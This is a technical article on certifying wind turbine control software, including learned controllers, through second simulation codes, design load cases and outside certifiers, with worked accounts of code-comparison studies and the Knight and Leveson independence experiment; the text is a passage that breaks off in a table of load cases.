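# Certifying learned control software: second simulation codes, design load cases and outside certifiers

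## The chain of checks and what each one examines

A controller is the software that reads a machine's sensors and commands its actuators. In a large wind turbine, it sets the blade angle and generator torque, which largely determine how hard the wind bends the blades and tower. To show that a turbine is strong enough, a manufacturer must therefore show how its controller behaves. The wind industry does this through a chain of checks. Engineers compute the loads with a simulation program and compare that program with a second one. They run the turbine and its controller through a prescribed list of situations, called design load cases, and submit the results to an independent certification body, which also expects a comparison of the computed loads with measurements on a prototype.

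Engineers built this chain for controllers whose rules they wrote themselves. Researchers now train controllers from data, and some also replace the simulation program with a learned model. Whether the chain still works in those cases depends on what each check examines.

### What a turbine controller does

A large turbine has up to three kinds of actuator, according to *A Tutorial on the Dynamics and Control of Wind Turbines* (Pao and Johnson, 2009). A yaw motor slowly turns the rotor to face the wind. Pitch motors rotate each blade about its long axis, which changes the force of the air on it. The generator resists the rotor with a torque that can change much faster than the rotor's speed. The basic control loops typically use only measurements of rotor speed, because the rotor disturbs the air around it and an instrument on the turbine therefore gives a poor reading of the wind that meets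 the blades.

The controller's task changes with the wind speed. The 2.5-megawatt turbine in Pao and Johnson's example stands idle below 6 metres per second. Between 6 and 11.7 metres per second, it captures as much energy as it can. At 11.7, its rated wind speed, it reaches full power, and in stronger wind the controller holds it there. Large turbines shut down above 20 to 30 metres per second.

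Below rated wind speed the controller keeps the blades at a fixed angle and works through the generator torque τ. A standard rule is

τ = Kω², with K = ½ρπR⁵ · Cp,max / λ*³

where ω is the rotor speed, ρ the density of air and R the rotor's radius. Cp is the fraction of the wind's power that the rotor captures, and λ is the tip-speed ratio, the speed of the blade tip divided by the speed of the wind. For a given blade angle Cp peaks at a single tip-speed ratio, λ*. On one 600-kilowatt research turbine the peak is 0.44, at a ratio of 7. To stay at the peak the rotor must speed up and slow down with the wind, and the torque rule achieves this without any measurement of the wind. The rotor's acceleration equals the wind's torque minus the generator's torque, divided by the rotor's inertia J. Putting the rule into that equation gives

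dω/dt = (ρπR⁵ω² / 2J) · (Cp/λ³ − Cp,max/λ*³)

The bracket is positive when the rotor turns too slowly for the wind, which makes the rotor accelerate, and negative when it turns too fast, which slows it. The weak point is K, which comes from a model of the rotor. Pao and Johnson report that a very common error of 5 percent in λ* can reduce the energy captured in this range of wind speeds by 1 to 3 percent.

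Above rated wind speed the torque stays at or near its maximum and the pitch motors take over. If e is the amount by which the rotor exceeds its rated speed, the controller commands a blade angle

β = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt

so that the blades respond both to the present error and to the error accumulated so far. This is a proportional-integral, or PI, controller; a PID controller adds a term for the rate of change. Since a degree of pitch has a different effect in different winds, engineers vary the two gains according to a table that they write beforehand. The rule fits on a few lines, and an engineer who reads it can form a fair idea of what it will do at a wind speed that nobody simulated. Only a fair idea, though: Pao and Johnson caution that the control loops interact with one another and with a flexible structure, so that the stability of the whole system is often difficult to establish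 fully.

The controller's effect on loads is most visible around rated wind speed. Thrust, the push of the wind along the rotor's axis, generally peaks there, because the wind is already strong and the blades have not yet begun to turn out of it. In *A reference open-source controller for fixed and floating offshore wind turbines*, Abbas, Zalkind and colleagues (2022) simulated the same standard 5-megawatt turbine in the same wind conditions with its usual reference controller and then with their own, ROSCO, which can limit thrust by pitching the blades early. That limit cut maximum thrust by more than 10 percent and reduced annual energy production by 1.7 percent. According to Pao and Johnson, the handover between torque control and pitch control causes the worst structural damage on some turbines.

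On a floating turbine, the ordinary blade-pitch rule can amplify the platform's motion. As the platform tips into the wind, the rotor meets faster air and the controller turns the blades to shed power. This reduces the thrust just when it would have pushed the platform back. Engineers call this negative damping. Abbas and colleagues added a term to the blade-pitch command that responds to tower-top movement. In their simulations of a 15-megawatt floating turbine, it reduced the platform's pitching motion by about 15 percent.

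Besides its normal control, a turbine has a protection system that brings it to a safe state when it passes a limit, such as a maximum rotor speed. An emergency stop may involve pitching the blades at full rate and applying a brake, and this can damage the machine. A controller that often triggers the protection system is therefore a poor one, even if the protection always works.

### The code, the controller and the turbine under control

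Discussions of turbine safety easily run together three different objects.

The simulation code is a program that computes the turbine's motion and loads from physical equations. Wind engineers call such codes aeroelastic because they couple air forces with the bending of the structure. Widely used codes include OpenFAST, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), Bladed, from the certification and engineering company DNV, and HAWC2, from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU).

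The controller software is a separate program from the simulator. Abbas and colleagues compile ROSCO on its own, and it exchanges signals with OpenFAST through an interface that follows Bladed's format. Bladed also separates the controller from the rotor model. According to DNV's documentation, users who want to simulate a control loop have to specify the controller's algorithm and the pitch actuator's response to commands, neither of which follows from the physics of the rotor.

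The loads on a turbine depend on the controller operating it. Engineers call the combination of the two a closed loop, because the controller and the plant (the physical machine together with the wind and waves acting on it) each respond to the other. Strictly, then, loads computed for a turbine under one controller are not evidence about the same turbine under another. *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026) tested several pitch controllers on a full-scale pitch system from a 3-megawatt turbine. The tests could not use one recording of wind loads for all the controllers, because both the commanded blade angle and the aerodynamic loads depend on the controller. The researchers instead simulated each controller in OpenFAST, recorded its commands and loads, and replayed them on the rig.

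### The order of the chain

| Step | What people do | Object under examination |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's code | Developers check that the program solves its equations correctly | Simulation code |
| Second code | Engineers run the same problem on another code and measure the difference | Simulation code |
| Design load cases | Designers simulate the turbine with its controller in prescribed situations | Turbine under control, as the code represents it |
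| Outside certifier | An independent body evaluates the design and may compute loads itself | Code, controller and turbine under control, largely through documents and calculations |
| Prototype measurements | Engineers measure loads on a real turbine and simulate the same conditions | Real turbine under control, and through it the code |

The first two steps belong to verification, which checks that software correctly solves the equations, or meets the specification, it was written for. Europe has long had several aeroelastic codes from different organisations, as ECN, the Dutch energy research centre, noted in a report on code verification. Designers and certifiers both depend on the results. ICM Chemnitz's *Wind Turbine Design Codes* compares four codes (alaska/Wind, Bladed, FAST and FLEX5) on the same problems. In one group of runs, the aerodynamic forces were switched off and a PI controller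 imposed a chosen motion on the rotor, pitch and yaw joints, so that masses and inertias could be checked without any influence from the wind. The controller was used only to move the joints and was not itself tested. The paper calls this exercise validation, a common usage, but it involves no measurement, and two codes can agree and both be wrong.

Validation in the stricter sense means checking by measurement that a model represents the real machine well enough for its intended use. DNV's *Wind turbine load comparison* describes the usual method, in which engineers measure loads on a prototype or a working turbine, reproduce the same conditions in the simulation and compare the two. A model that is adequate for one use may not be adequate for another. *POD-Based Sparse Stochastic Estimation of Wind Turbine Blade Vibrations* (2025) ran OpenFAST with the ROSCO controller and treated the tower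 as perfectly rigid. That may be a reasonable simplification for a study of blade vibration, but the same model could not be used to assess tower fatigue.

The design load cases come between the code comparison and the measurements. Each combines a mode of operation, such as normal running or idling, with a wind condition and a type of load, as DTU's *The IEC 61400-1 turbine safety standard* explains; some cases also include a fault. IEC 61400-1 is the main international design standard for wind turbines. An ultimate load might break a part at once, while a fatigue load wears it out over the turbine's twenty-year design life. Engineers express fatigue as a single figure, the damage-equivalent load, which is the constant load range that would cause the same damage over a fixed number of cycles as the varying load history. The controller's behaviour enters the structural calculation through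 simulations of these load cases, whose accuracy is limited by that of the simulation code.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a design meets a named standard. The typical example is a type certificate for a turbine model, which DNV issues only after modules on design, manufacturing and testing (DNV, 2016). The certifier's work covers every object in the chain. *New certification scheme for type and component certification of wind turbines*, from DNV GL (now DNV), lists one standard for loads and another for control and protection systems. Certifiers have also examined simulation codes directly. NREL's *Software Development, Modeling, and Analysis* reports that in 2005 NREL worked with the German certifier Germanischer Lloyd to get approval for two NREL codes. Many American manufacturers already relied on those codes for their design loads, but European certifiers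 had not accepted them.

The steps overlap in time. Prototype tests are normally part of certification, and under a procedure that DNV GL describes, the certifier checks the design while it is still being developed, when changes are cheaper. DNV's *Wind turbine control system design* also lists tests of the controller software itself: real-time runs with the program on the industrial computers that turbines use and Bladed simulating the turbine, followed by factory tests with real hardware and checks during commissioning. These tests can catch a crash or a badly wired signal, but they do not replace the load cases.

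The standards are still changing. Damiani and Davis (2024), in *Design Load Basis Guidance for Distributed Wind Turbines*, reported that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61400-1, was writing new standards on the verification and validation of load calculations.

### Two places where learning enters

The first possibility is to run a learned controller in a conventional simulation code. In *Control of a Wind-Turbine via Machine Learning techniques*, Schena, Gillyns and colleagues (2022) built two controllers for torque and pitch, one with reinforcement learning and one with Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings by fitting a statistical model to the results of earlier trials. Neither controller used a mathematical model of the turbine's dynamics. In simulation, both were candidates to replace a PID controller, and they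 found that such methods could raise power while lowering loads. *Reinforcement learning to maximise wind turbine energy generation* (2024) extends the approach to controlling yaw, pitch and rotor speed together and also reports better results than a PID controller.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical score. At each moment the program, usually a neural network, receives the state of the machine (rotor speed and blade angle, for example) and outputs an action, such as a change of pitch. The simulation code computes what happens next. A formula chosen by the engineers, called the reward, turns the result into a number, perhaps the power produced minus a penalty for bending the blades. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀,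 r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. After many repetitions the network contains a control rule that nobody wrote. The engineers chose only what to reward, so if they leave tower loads out of the formula, training does not penalize actions that strain the tower.

Researchers call such controllers "model-free", which can mislead because the simulation a controller learns in may itself rely on a physical model. Schena and colleagues' simulation, for example, computed torque and blade loads with blade element momentum theory, a standard method that treats each blade as a row of short sections. A controller trained in such a simulation may learn to exploit its errors, and testing the controller in the same simulation would be unlikely to reveal this.

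The second possibility is to replace the simulation code. OpenFAST solves the equations for each part of the turbine and for the coupling between the parts, and *Data-Driven Modeling Approaches for Optimal Control and Control Co-Design* (2025) gives the amount of computation this takes as a reason to look for something faster. A learned plant model is fitted to data from a simulation code or a real machine and predicts motion or loads directly. Engineers also call it a surrogate when it stands in for the code. It can be combined with a conventional controller or a learned one. If the controller is also learned, neither half of the closed loop consists of rules or equations written by an engineer.

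It also matters when a learned controller stops learning. With frozen weights, engineers end the training, store the network and install that exact version. The network may be hard to interpret, but it is fixed, so a certifier can at least identify what the designer tested. With changing weights, the controller continues to learn on the turbine. This has a sound purpose because blades wear and collect dirt, and Pao and Johnson describe adaptive methods that retune conventional controllers for that reason. A table of gains also changes a controller's response during operation, but the table itself stays the same. A network that keeps learning can, after a year of operation, follow a rule that no one has tested in any load case.

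Each check depends on something that a hand-written controller and a physics-based code provide more or less automatically. A second code is useful because another team can program the same physics independently, but a learned plant model may contain no equations to reprogram. A finite list of load cases is convincing partly because a PI controller is unlikely to behave completely differently between two neighbouring wind speeds, which is less obvious for a neural network. A certificate and a prototype test are valid for later turbines only if those turbines run the software that the engineers examined. Which of these checks rest on assumptions that a learned component removes, and can anything replace them?

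## Comparing one simulation code with another

Nobody can check by hand the thousands of load values that an aeroelastic code produces, so engineers compare them with those of a second code. In *On the Role of Code Comparisons in Verification and Validation* (2003), Timothy Trucano, Martin Pilch and William Oberkampf of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States examined what such a comparison is worth. Their argument can be put as an inequality:

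|Code1 − Truth| ≤ |Code1 − Code2| + |Code2 − Truth|

The left side is the error of the code being examined, which is what an engineer wants to know. Comparing the two codes gives only the first term on the right. The last term is the error of the second code, and unless someone has established it separately, the inequality puts no limit on the left side.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the true bending moment at the root of a blade is 10.0 in some unit, and two codes compute 9.3 and 9.2. The codes agree to about 1 percent, which would reassure an engineer who sees only their results, but the first code is 7 percent too low. The inequality holds, since the first code's error of 0.7 is less than the sum of the difference between the codes, 0.1, and the second code's error, 0.8. Of these three numbers, the engineer knows only the difference between the codes.

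The reason is easier to see if each code's error is split into a part c that both codes share and a part e that belongs to one code alone:

Code1 = Truth + c + e₁

Code2 = Truth + c + e₂

Code1 − Code2 = e₁ − e₂

In the example, c could be −0.75, with e₁ = +0.05 and e₂ = −0.05. The shared error is then fifteen times as large as either private error, but it cancels when one code's result is subtracted from the other's. Adding more codes that contain c does not help, because the average of ten such codes will still be near Truth + c, and their close agreement will look like strong evidence of accuracy.

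Two simulation codes can share an error because they use the same approximation for the air flow, the same wind-tunnel data for the blade sections or the same file of turbine properties. Two learned models can also share an error if they were trained on the same data.

Verification judges a code against the exact solution of the equations, and validation judges it against the load on the real turbine. Two codes can solve the equations exactly and still get the real load wrong, which is why Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf call using code comparisons for validation improper and dangerous. They accept that a comparison can contribute something to verification, but want other checks done first.

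### Checks that need no second code

The better checks compare a code with an answer that is known to be right. The most demanding of them is the order-of-accuracy test, which examines how the error shrinks as the calculation becomes finer. A simulation code divides a blade into short sections and time into short steps, so its solution is always approximate. If h is the size of a section or step, the error of a correctly programmed method behaves, for small h, like

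E(h) ≈ C · hᵖ

where C is a constant and p, the order of the method, follows from its mathematics. Halving h should divide the error by 2ᵖ. The engineer runs the code at several values of h and computes the order that it achieves:

p = log₂ [E(h) / E(h/2)]

If the errors are 0.080, 0.020 and 0.005 on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, the observed order is 2. Suppose the method should have order 2, but a programmer has used a cruder formula at the blade tip. The error on the finest grid may still look harmless, but it will fall by only half at each refinement, or stop falling, which reveals the mistake. A comparison with another code at one grid size could easily miss it, since a difference of a percent or two rarely alarms anyone.

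The test needs an exact solution, and a flexible rotor in turbulent wind has none. Engineers get round this by choosing the solution first. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with damping d, a crude stand-in for a vibrating blade:

m·x″ + d·x′ + k·x = F(t)

In the method of manufactured solutions, an engineer chooses the answer first and then works out the force that would produce it. For the equation m·x″ + d·x′ + k·x = F(t), choosing x = sin t gives F(t) = (k − m)·sin t + d·cos t. The engineer runs the code with that force, and any departure from sin t is an error in the code. The motion need not be realistic, because the test only checks whether the code solves its equations correctly.

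The test cannot show whether a code's equations suit a real turbine. A code can achieve a perfect order of accuracy while solving an equation that omits a way in which real blades twist. The test also needs smooth behaviour, whereas a turbine model contains tables for stalled flow, limits on blade pitch and switches between control modes, any of which can lower the observed order without a programming mistake. Users of a commercial code may also be unable to insert the artificial force that the test requires. It is therefore reasonable to test the separate parts of a code in this way and still want a test of the whole turbine model.

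### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Engineers often trust a second code because different people wrote it. Two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so agreement between them should be good evidence that their results are correct. Software engineers once made a similar argument for writing critical programs twice. They proposed running both versions on many test cases and accepting the output wherever the two agreed, so that they wouldn't have to work out the right answers themselves.

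Comparing one code with another relies on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, and produced 241 yes-or-no results for each set of data. A program entered the experiment only after it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

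The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of the tests. If they had also failed independently, coincidences would have been rare: two programs that each fail once in a thousand tests should fail together only once in a million. For N programs with failure probabilities p₁ to p_N, the probability that two or more fail on the same test is

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

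where P₀, the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), is the probability that none fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. The individual failure rates that Knight and Leveson published imply about 126 coincident failures in a million tests. They counted 1,255. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The excess lay about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

The shared faults were not identical. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for one extreme value of the angle between them, forgetting that the other extreme also describes a line. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of their logic differed,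 but the first program failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson traced involved programs from both universities. They did not blame the specification, which had already been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading capable people to make mistakes in the same places.

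Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other applications, and that it did not show multi-version programming to be useless. The programs in their experiment had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer among them also produced faults that others shared. Proponents of multi-version programming still attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it, and that it tested only whether failures were statistically independent. The same hypothesis matters when comparing aeroelastic codes. If anything, people who write wind turbine codes are less independent than the students were, since they read one another's papers and often implement the same published corrections.

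Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by giving the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running software. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million tests they found 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle through the three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language did not remove the mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) raises the general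 concern that generated programs no longer come from separate teams and can differ only through choices such as the model, the language and the prompt.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per program to 131 per group, when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed errors made by only one program but not those shared by several, which is consistent with the algebra of c and e.

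### How Germanischer Lloyd came to accept NREL's codes

The approval of two NREL codes in 2005 rested on a comparison of this kind. Buhl and Manjock (2006), in *A Comparison of Wind Turbine Aeroelastic Codes Used for Certification*, describe it with unusual frankness, considering that Buhl worked for NREL and Manjock for the certifier, Germanischer Lloyd. Three codes took part:

- FAST, the predecessor of OpenFAST, is NREL's own wind turbine code. It describes the bending of blades and tower with a few characteristic shapes and at that time had at most 18 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving.
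- ADAMS is a commercial program for machines of all kinds, including cars and spacecraft. It represents a flexible part as a chain of masses joined by springs, and its models of the two turbines had 386 and 338 degrees of freedom.
- DHAT is Germanischer Lloyd's own code. Its structural method resembled that of FAST, but it had its own aerodynamics and its own pitch controllers.

FAST and ADAMS were not fully independent. Both used the AeroDyn library to compute the air forces, and FAST generated the input files for the ADAMS models. Germanischer Lloyd also took the turbine properties for its DHAT model from the FAST files. If the blade stiffness in those files had been wrong, all three models would have shared the error, and comparing their results would not have revealed it.

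The partners had wanted to use a commercial turbine, but exchanging proprietary data proved too burdensome, so they chose two turbines with public designs. One was a 10-metre, two-bladed research machine rated at 20 kilowatts, which NREL had built to be extremely stiff and had tested in a NASA wind tunnel. The other, WindPACT, was a 1.5-megawatt turbine with a 70-metre rotor and had never been built.

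The tests went from simple to difficult. The partners began with total masses, inertias and natural frequencies, then turned the turbines in a vacuum, first about the yaw axis with the rotor still and then with the rotor spinning. The results agreed well, so the models at least had the same masses in the same places. Next they parked the rotor, blew a steady 60 m/s wind flat against the blades and stopped the wind instantly. The wind had bent the WindPACT blades back by several metres. FAST and ADAMS agreed perfectly on the bending moment at the blade root, and DHAT came close.

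The codes disagreed on other loads in the same test. As a blade bends, its surface tilts, so part of the air force pulls along the blade. FAST and ADAMS included this, while DHAT applied the force as if the blade were still straight and computed only gravity in that direction. Only ADAMS allowed the blades to twist. Their tips turned by more than six degrees, which was probably why ADAMS gave a much higher rolling moment at the yaw bearing. DHAT, the certifier's reference code, was less complete in both respects. |Code2 − Truth| was therefore too large to ignore, and for some loads it may well have exceeded the error of the codes under examination.

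The next test was the first to include the controller, and it added a gust of 10 metres per second to a steady wind of 15. FAST had no model of the pitch actuator and set each blade to the commanded angle immediately, while DHAT did so after a fixed delay. ADAMS did model the actuator, but the default settings made it so slow that the blades could not turn at even one degree per second, which distorted all the loads on the turbine. Nobody noticed the problem until the partners had run every test case and begun writing their report.

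The decisive tests were ten-minute simulations of normal operation in turbulent wind, at average speeds from 5 to 25 metres per second. At 9 metres per second and below, where the blades hardly need to pitch, FAST and ADAMS gave exactly the same power for the WindPACT turbine. Above that speed, their results diverged. At 25 metres per second, the ADAMS blades took about 50 seconds to reach their proper angle of 30 degrees, and the loads were very high until then. Even so, the partners' counts of fatigue cycles in the main bending moment at the blade root were similar for all three codes, so that load alone would not have revealed the faulty actuator.

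The two NREL codes, FAST and ADAMS, shared an error. In both, the tower started shaking early in each run and was still shaking when recording began at ten seconds, which inflated the largest thrust loads at the yaw bearing. Buhl and Manjock think the probable cause was a change of method inside AeroDyn, which switched from a simpler aerodynamic method to a more elaborate one after the first second and left the blades at the wrong angle. Comparing FAST with ADAMS would have shown little wrong, because both used AeroDyn. The comparison with DHAT made the error obvious, because DHAT settled almost immediately.

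NREL had replaced the turbine's original pitch controller with what it took to be a simple PID controller, and Germanischer Lloyd tuned its own PID controller to imitate it. After the study was complete, NREL discovered that its program was not a true PID controller. It calculated a desired pitch rate and then commanded only the change in pitch angle that this rate would produce in a single time step. Other changes to the controller had lowered the maximum power from 1.5 to 1.2 megawatts, which the partners accepted to save time because there was no real turbine to compare the results with. Buhl and Manjock attribute many of the differences for this turbine to the controllers, so an exercise meant to compare simulation codes was to a considerable extent a comparison of control systems.

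Germanischer Lloyd concluded that the differences were "within reason" and declared FAST and ADAMS acceptable for certifying onshore turbines. Neither code was compared with test data, for lack of time and money. The decision was defensible as a judgement that the two codes were about as good as the one the certifier already used. It was not validation by the standard of Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, and Buhl and Manjock do not claim that it was.

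### Eight codes and three real turbines

Finding how much error a group of codes shares requires comparing their results with measurements. A European project did this between 1998 and 2001 with eight codes from five countries, including Bladed and HAWC, the forerunner of HAWC2. *Verification of European Wind Turbine Design Codes* (Schepers, Heijdra and colleagues, 2002) compares the computed loads with measurements on three turbines: a 500-kilowatt machine in Denmark, another in hilly country on Crete and a 750-kilowatt machine in the Netherlands. The first two ran at constant speed with fixed blades, and the third had variable speed and active pitch control.

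The comparison had two rounds. In the first, as in a real design, the participants did not see the measured loads, though they knew some of the turbines' natural frequencies. In the second, they could correct mistakes and tune uncertain inputs to the measurements. Seven of the eight codes used blade element momentum theory for the air forces. Very roughly, the results were as follows.

| Load | Spread among the codes | Difference from measurement |
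|---|---|---|
| Average blade loads | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Fatigue loads on the blades | about 15% | 5–20% |
| Fatigue loads on shaft, tower and nacelle | 20–30% | 10–40% |
| Extreme loads in special situations | larger than in normal operation | 50% in some cases |

These figures make the codes look slightly more accurate than they were. The project compared the measurement with the midpoint between the highest and lowest computed values, so codes that erred in opposite directions could produce a small difference even if every code was wrong. Schepers and colleagues warn of this, so they report the spread as well. They also left out obvious outliers, which usually came from input errors.

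The most telling case was a test that simulated a fault on the Dutch turbine. The engineers fixed one blade at its working angle, turned the other two out of the wind, disconnected the generator and let the rotor idle. The real rotor turned, but in the first round most participants' codes predicted that it would not. Without a measurement, a comparison of the codes would have favoured the wrong answer. In the second round, some participants prescribed the measured rotor speed in their codes, which improved the match but did not explain why the earlier predictions had failed.

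The differences had many causes besides the physics in the codes. Some participants misunderstood the Dutch turbine's pitch control algorithm. Doubling the assumed structural damping from 1 to 2 percent reduced some loads by about 15 percent, and changing the angle between rotor and wind by 7 to 10 degrees altered loads by 15 to 20 percent. A simulated turbulent wind starts from a random number, and two winds with identical statistics could give fatigue loads that differed by about 10 percent in either direction. Unless two codes receive the same sequence of gusts, a disagreement of that size may not reflect any difference between the codes.

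Tuning inputs to match measurements can hide a fault in the codes. For the Danish turbine, adding seven degrees to the measured yaw angle reduced the error in some loads from 60 percent to 10 percent, and the project adopted the correction although nothing in the measurement itself had suggested an error. The sensor may have been wrong, or the added angle may have compensated for a fault that the codes shared. Across the project, tuning did not bring the results much closer to the measurements because too many inputs were uncertain, and the spread among the codes grew slightly.

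The project also produced a database of computed and measured loads that developers could use to test later versions of their codes. Before the project, neither manufacturers nor certifiers had been sure how far to trust the codes, according to *Verifying the design codes for European wind turbine*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

Comparisons for offshore turbines later followed the same path, first checking codes against one another and then against measurements. The Offshore Code Comparison Collaboration, OC3, began in 2005 under the International Energy Agency's wind programme. Participants modelled NREL's 5-megawatt reference turbine on several foundations, including a floating one, and compared the codes only with one another. The next round, OC4, did the same for other structures, including a floating platform with three large columns.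 OC5 added measurements from a 1:50 scale model of that platform in a wave tank. The codes gave decent estimates overall but fairly consistently underestimated the loads on the tower and the upwind mooring line, partly because their wave forces were too weak at some frequencies. Comparing codes with one another cannot reveal an error that many of them make in the same direction. OC6 investigated the causes, and in its fourth phase participants compared their models with tank tests of a newer floating design, the TetraSpar. The models predicted the platform's motion reasonably well, but their results for the upwind mooring line varied widely.

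### Running one controller in two codes

Much of the confusion in the NREL comparison arose because each simulation code had its own version of the controller. The usual fix is to compile the controller once as a dynamic-link library (DLL), a file of compiled code that other programs can call while they run, and have both simulation codes load it.

At regular intervals, the simulation code writes the current time, rotor speed, blade angles and other sensor values into an agreed list of numbers and calls the library. The controller reads the list, updates its stored values, such as the accumulated error of a PI controller, and writes back the requested blade angle and generator torque. The simulation code then advances the turbine to the next step. Bladed's format for this list became a common standard, and the organisers of OC3 distributed the controller for their reference turbine in this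 form. A manufacturer can hand over such a file without revealing how the controller works. The library can contain a table of gains or a trained neural network, because the interface passes the same numbers in either case.

A shared library would have prevented the error with the imitation PID controller that was not actually a PID controller. It would not have caught the slow actuator, because the actuator belongs to the simulated machine and the library only issues the command. The codes can also call the library at different intervals or start it from different conditions. Sharing the library also puts any mistake in the controller into both runs, so the mistake becomes part of c and cancels. Engineers therefore learn more about the simulation codes but nothing about whether the controller is any good.

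Perez-Becker, Papi and colleagues used this approach in *Is the Blade Element Momentum Theory overestimating Wind Turbine Loads?* to isolate a single difference between two codes. OpenFAST ran with blade element momentum theory, which divides the rotor into rings, treats each ring independently and adds corrections for the effects this leaves out. QBlade, from the Technical University of Berlin, ran with a lifting-line method, in which each blade sheds a wake of small vortices and the code computes how they change the wind at the rotor. This makes most of the corrections unnecessary but needs much more computation. Both codes used the same structural model, blade section data, turbulent winds and controller, with identical controller settings.

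They simulated a 10-megawatt reference turbine in normal operation, with 66 ten-minute runs in each code. Compared with OpenFAST, the lifting-line code gave the following results:

- The lifetime damage-equivalent load was 9 percent lower for the main bending moments at the blade root and the tower base.
- At the yaw bearing it was 3 to 4 percent lower.
- The largest bending moment at the blade root was 3 percent lower, whereas the largest at the tower base was 2 percent higher.

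Part of the difference arose through the controller. In a steady wind of 8 metres per second, QBlade's lifting-line code computed 4.6 percent more rotor power than OpenFAST, so its simulated rotor sped up sooner. At 11 metres per second, the rotor had reached its rated speed in QBlade but not in OpenFAST, so the same control software was working in a different mode. In turbulent wind averaging 12 metres per second, the rotor speed varied only about half as much in QBlade as in OpenFAST. An error in the aerodynamics can thus change the operating condition as well as the loads. Perez-Becker and colleagues had tuned the controller with blade element momentum theory and deliberately did not retune it for QBlade. This made the comparison cleaner, but a designer using QBlade would have tuned the controller differently and might have obtained different loads.

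Perez-Becker and colleagues expect the lifting-line method to be more accurate because it makes fewer assumptions about the wake. This is a sound physical argument rather than a measurement, and the study covered only one version of each method. The structural model that both codes shared may also matter more than the differences in their aerodynamics. It did not allow the blades to twist, although twisting changes the angle at which the air meets the blade. The study cites earlier work by Saverin and others in which changing the structural model affected pitch control and blade deflection much more than changing the aerodynamic model did. Perez-Becker and colleagues kept the simpler structure in both codes so that they could trace every difference to the aerodynamics, and any error due to the missing twist cancelled out in the comparison.

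### What disagreement can show

Developers of wind turbine codes can fairly reply that comparisons reveal mistakes. Earlier comparisons with ADAMS had exposed so many weaknesses in FAST that NREL began a major overhaul of the code in 2002. The 2005 comparison revealed the slow actuator and the start-up fault in AeroDyn, which NREL corrected in the next version. In the European project, the improvements between the first and second rounds came mostly from correcting input errors and only occasionally from tuning. An order-of-accuracy test would have revealed hardly any of these mistakes, because a code can solve its equations correctly even when an actuator has the wrong settings.

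The inequality itself supports the reply. Exchanging the terms gives

|Code1 − Code2| ≤ |Code1 − Truth| + |Code2 − Truth|

so if two codes differ by 2.0, at least one of them is wrong by 1.0 or more, whatever the truth may be. No such conclusion follows from agreement. A comparison is therefore a reasonable way to look for faults and a poor way to estimate accuracy, and the trouble begins when people stop looking because the curves lie on top of one another.

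A comparison used in this way is most useful when the codes have little in common. The aerodynamic results from FAST and ADAMS agreed very well because both codes used the same routines, and the start-up fault came to light only through the third, somewhat old-fashioned code. The order of the tests also matters. The models had already matched in a vacuum, so the partners could rule out wrong masses when differences appeared in the wind. They could not separate the remaining causes as easily, because a faulty actuator, different controllers and missing blade twist all affected the later runs at once. Buhl and Manjock proposed to correct the modelling errors and then make the ADAMS blades artificially stiff against twisting, to see whether the differences at the yaw bearing would disappear.

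## Running a controller through the design load cases

Once engineers trust a simulation code, they use it to find out how the controller affects the turbine. They cannot simulate a turbine's full twenty-year life, so they simulate the design load cases in IEC 61400-1. Each case specifies an operating state, a wind condition, sometimes a fault, and either an ultimate or a fatigue analysis.

The current list of design load cases comes from the fourth edition of the standard, IEC's *Wind energy generation systems* (2019). The IEC amended that edition in December 2025 and published the combined text as edition 4.1, IEC's *Wind energy generation systems* (2025). CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, adopted the amendment unchanged in *EN IEC 61400-1:2019/A1:2026* (2026), and its member countries have until February 2027 to make it a national standard.

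The fourth edition revised the cases in which something fails during power production. The amendment keeps the same groups of cases and mostly changes how engineers calculate with them. It formally defines the damage-equivalent load, gives two descriptions of normal turbulence and sets load levels for checking that parts work properly in everyday use. It also adds a shorter procedure for minor design changes, such as controller updates.

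### The cases and the number of runs

Manufacturers rarely publish their full lists of simulations, but DTU has published the one it uses for research. *Design Load Basis for onshore turbines* (Hansen, Thomsen and colleagues, 2015) gives the winds, faults and safety factors for every case. The list follows the third edition, so its fault cases differ somewhat from the current ones.

| Situation | Load cases | Runs | What happens |
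|---|---|---|---|
| Power production | 1.1–1.5 | 483 | Normal and extreme turbulence, a gust with a direction change, uneven wind across the rotor |
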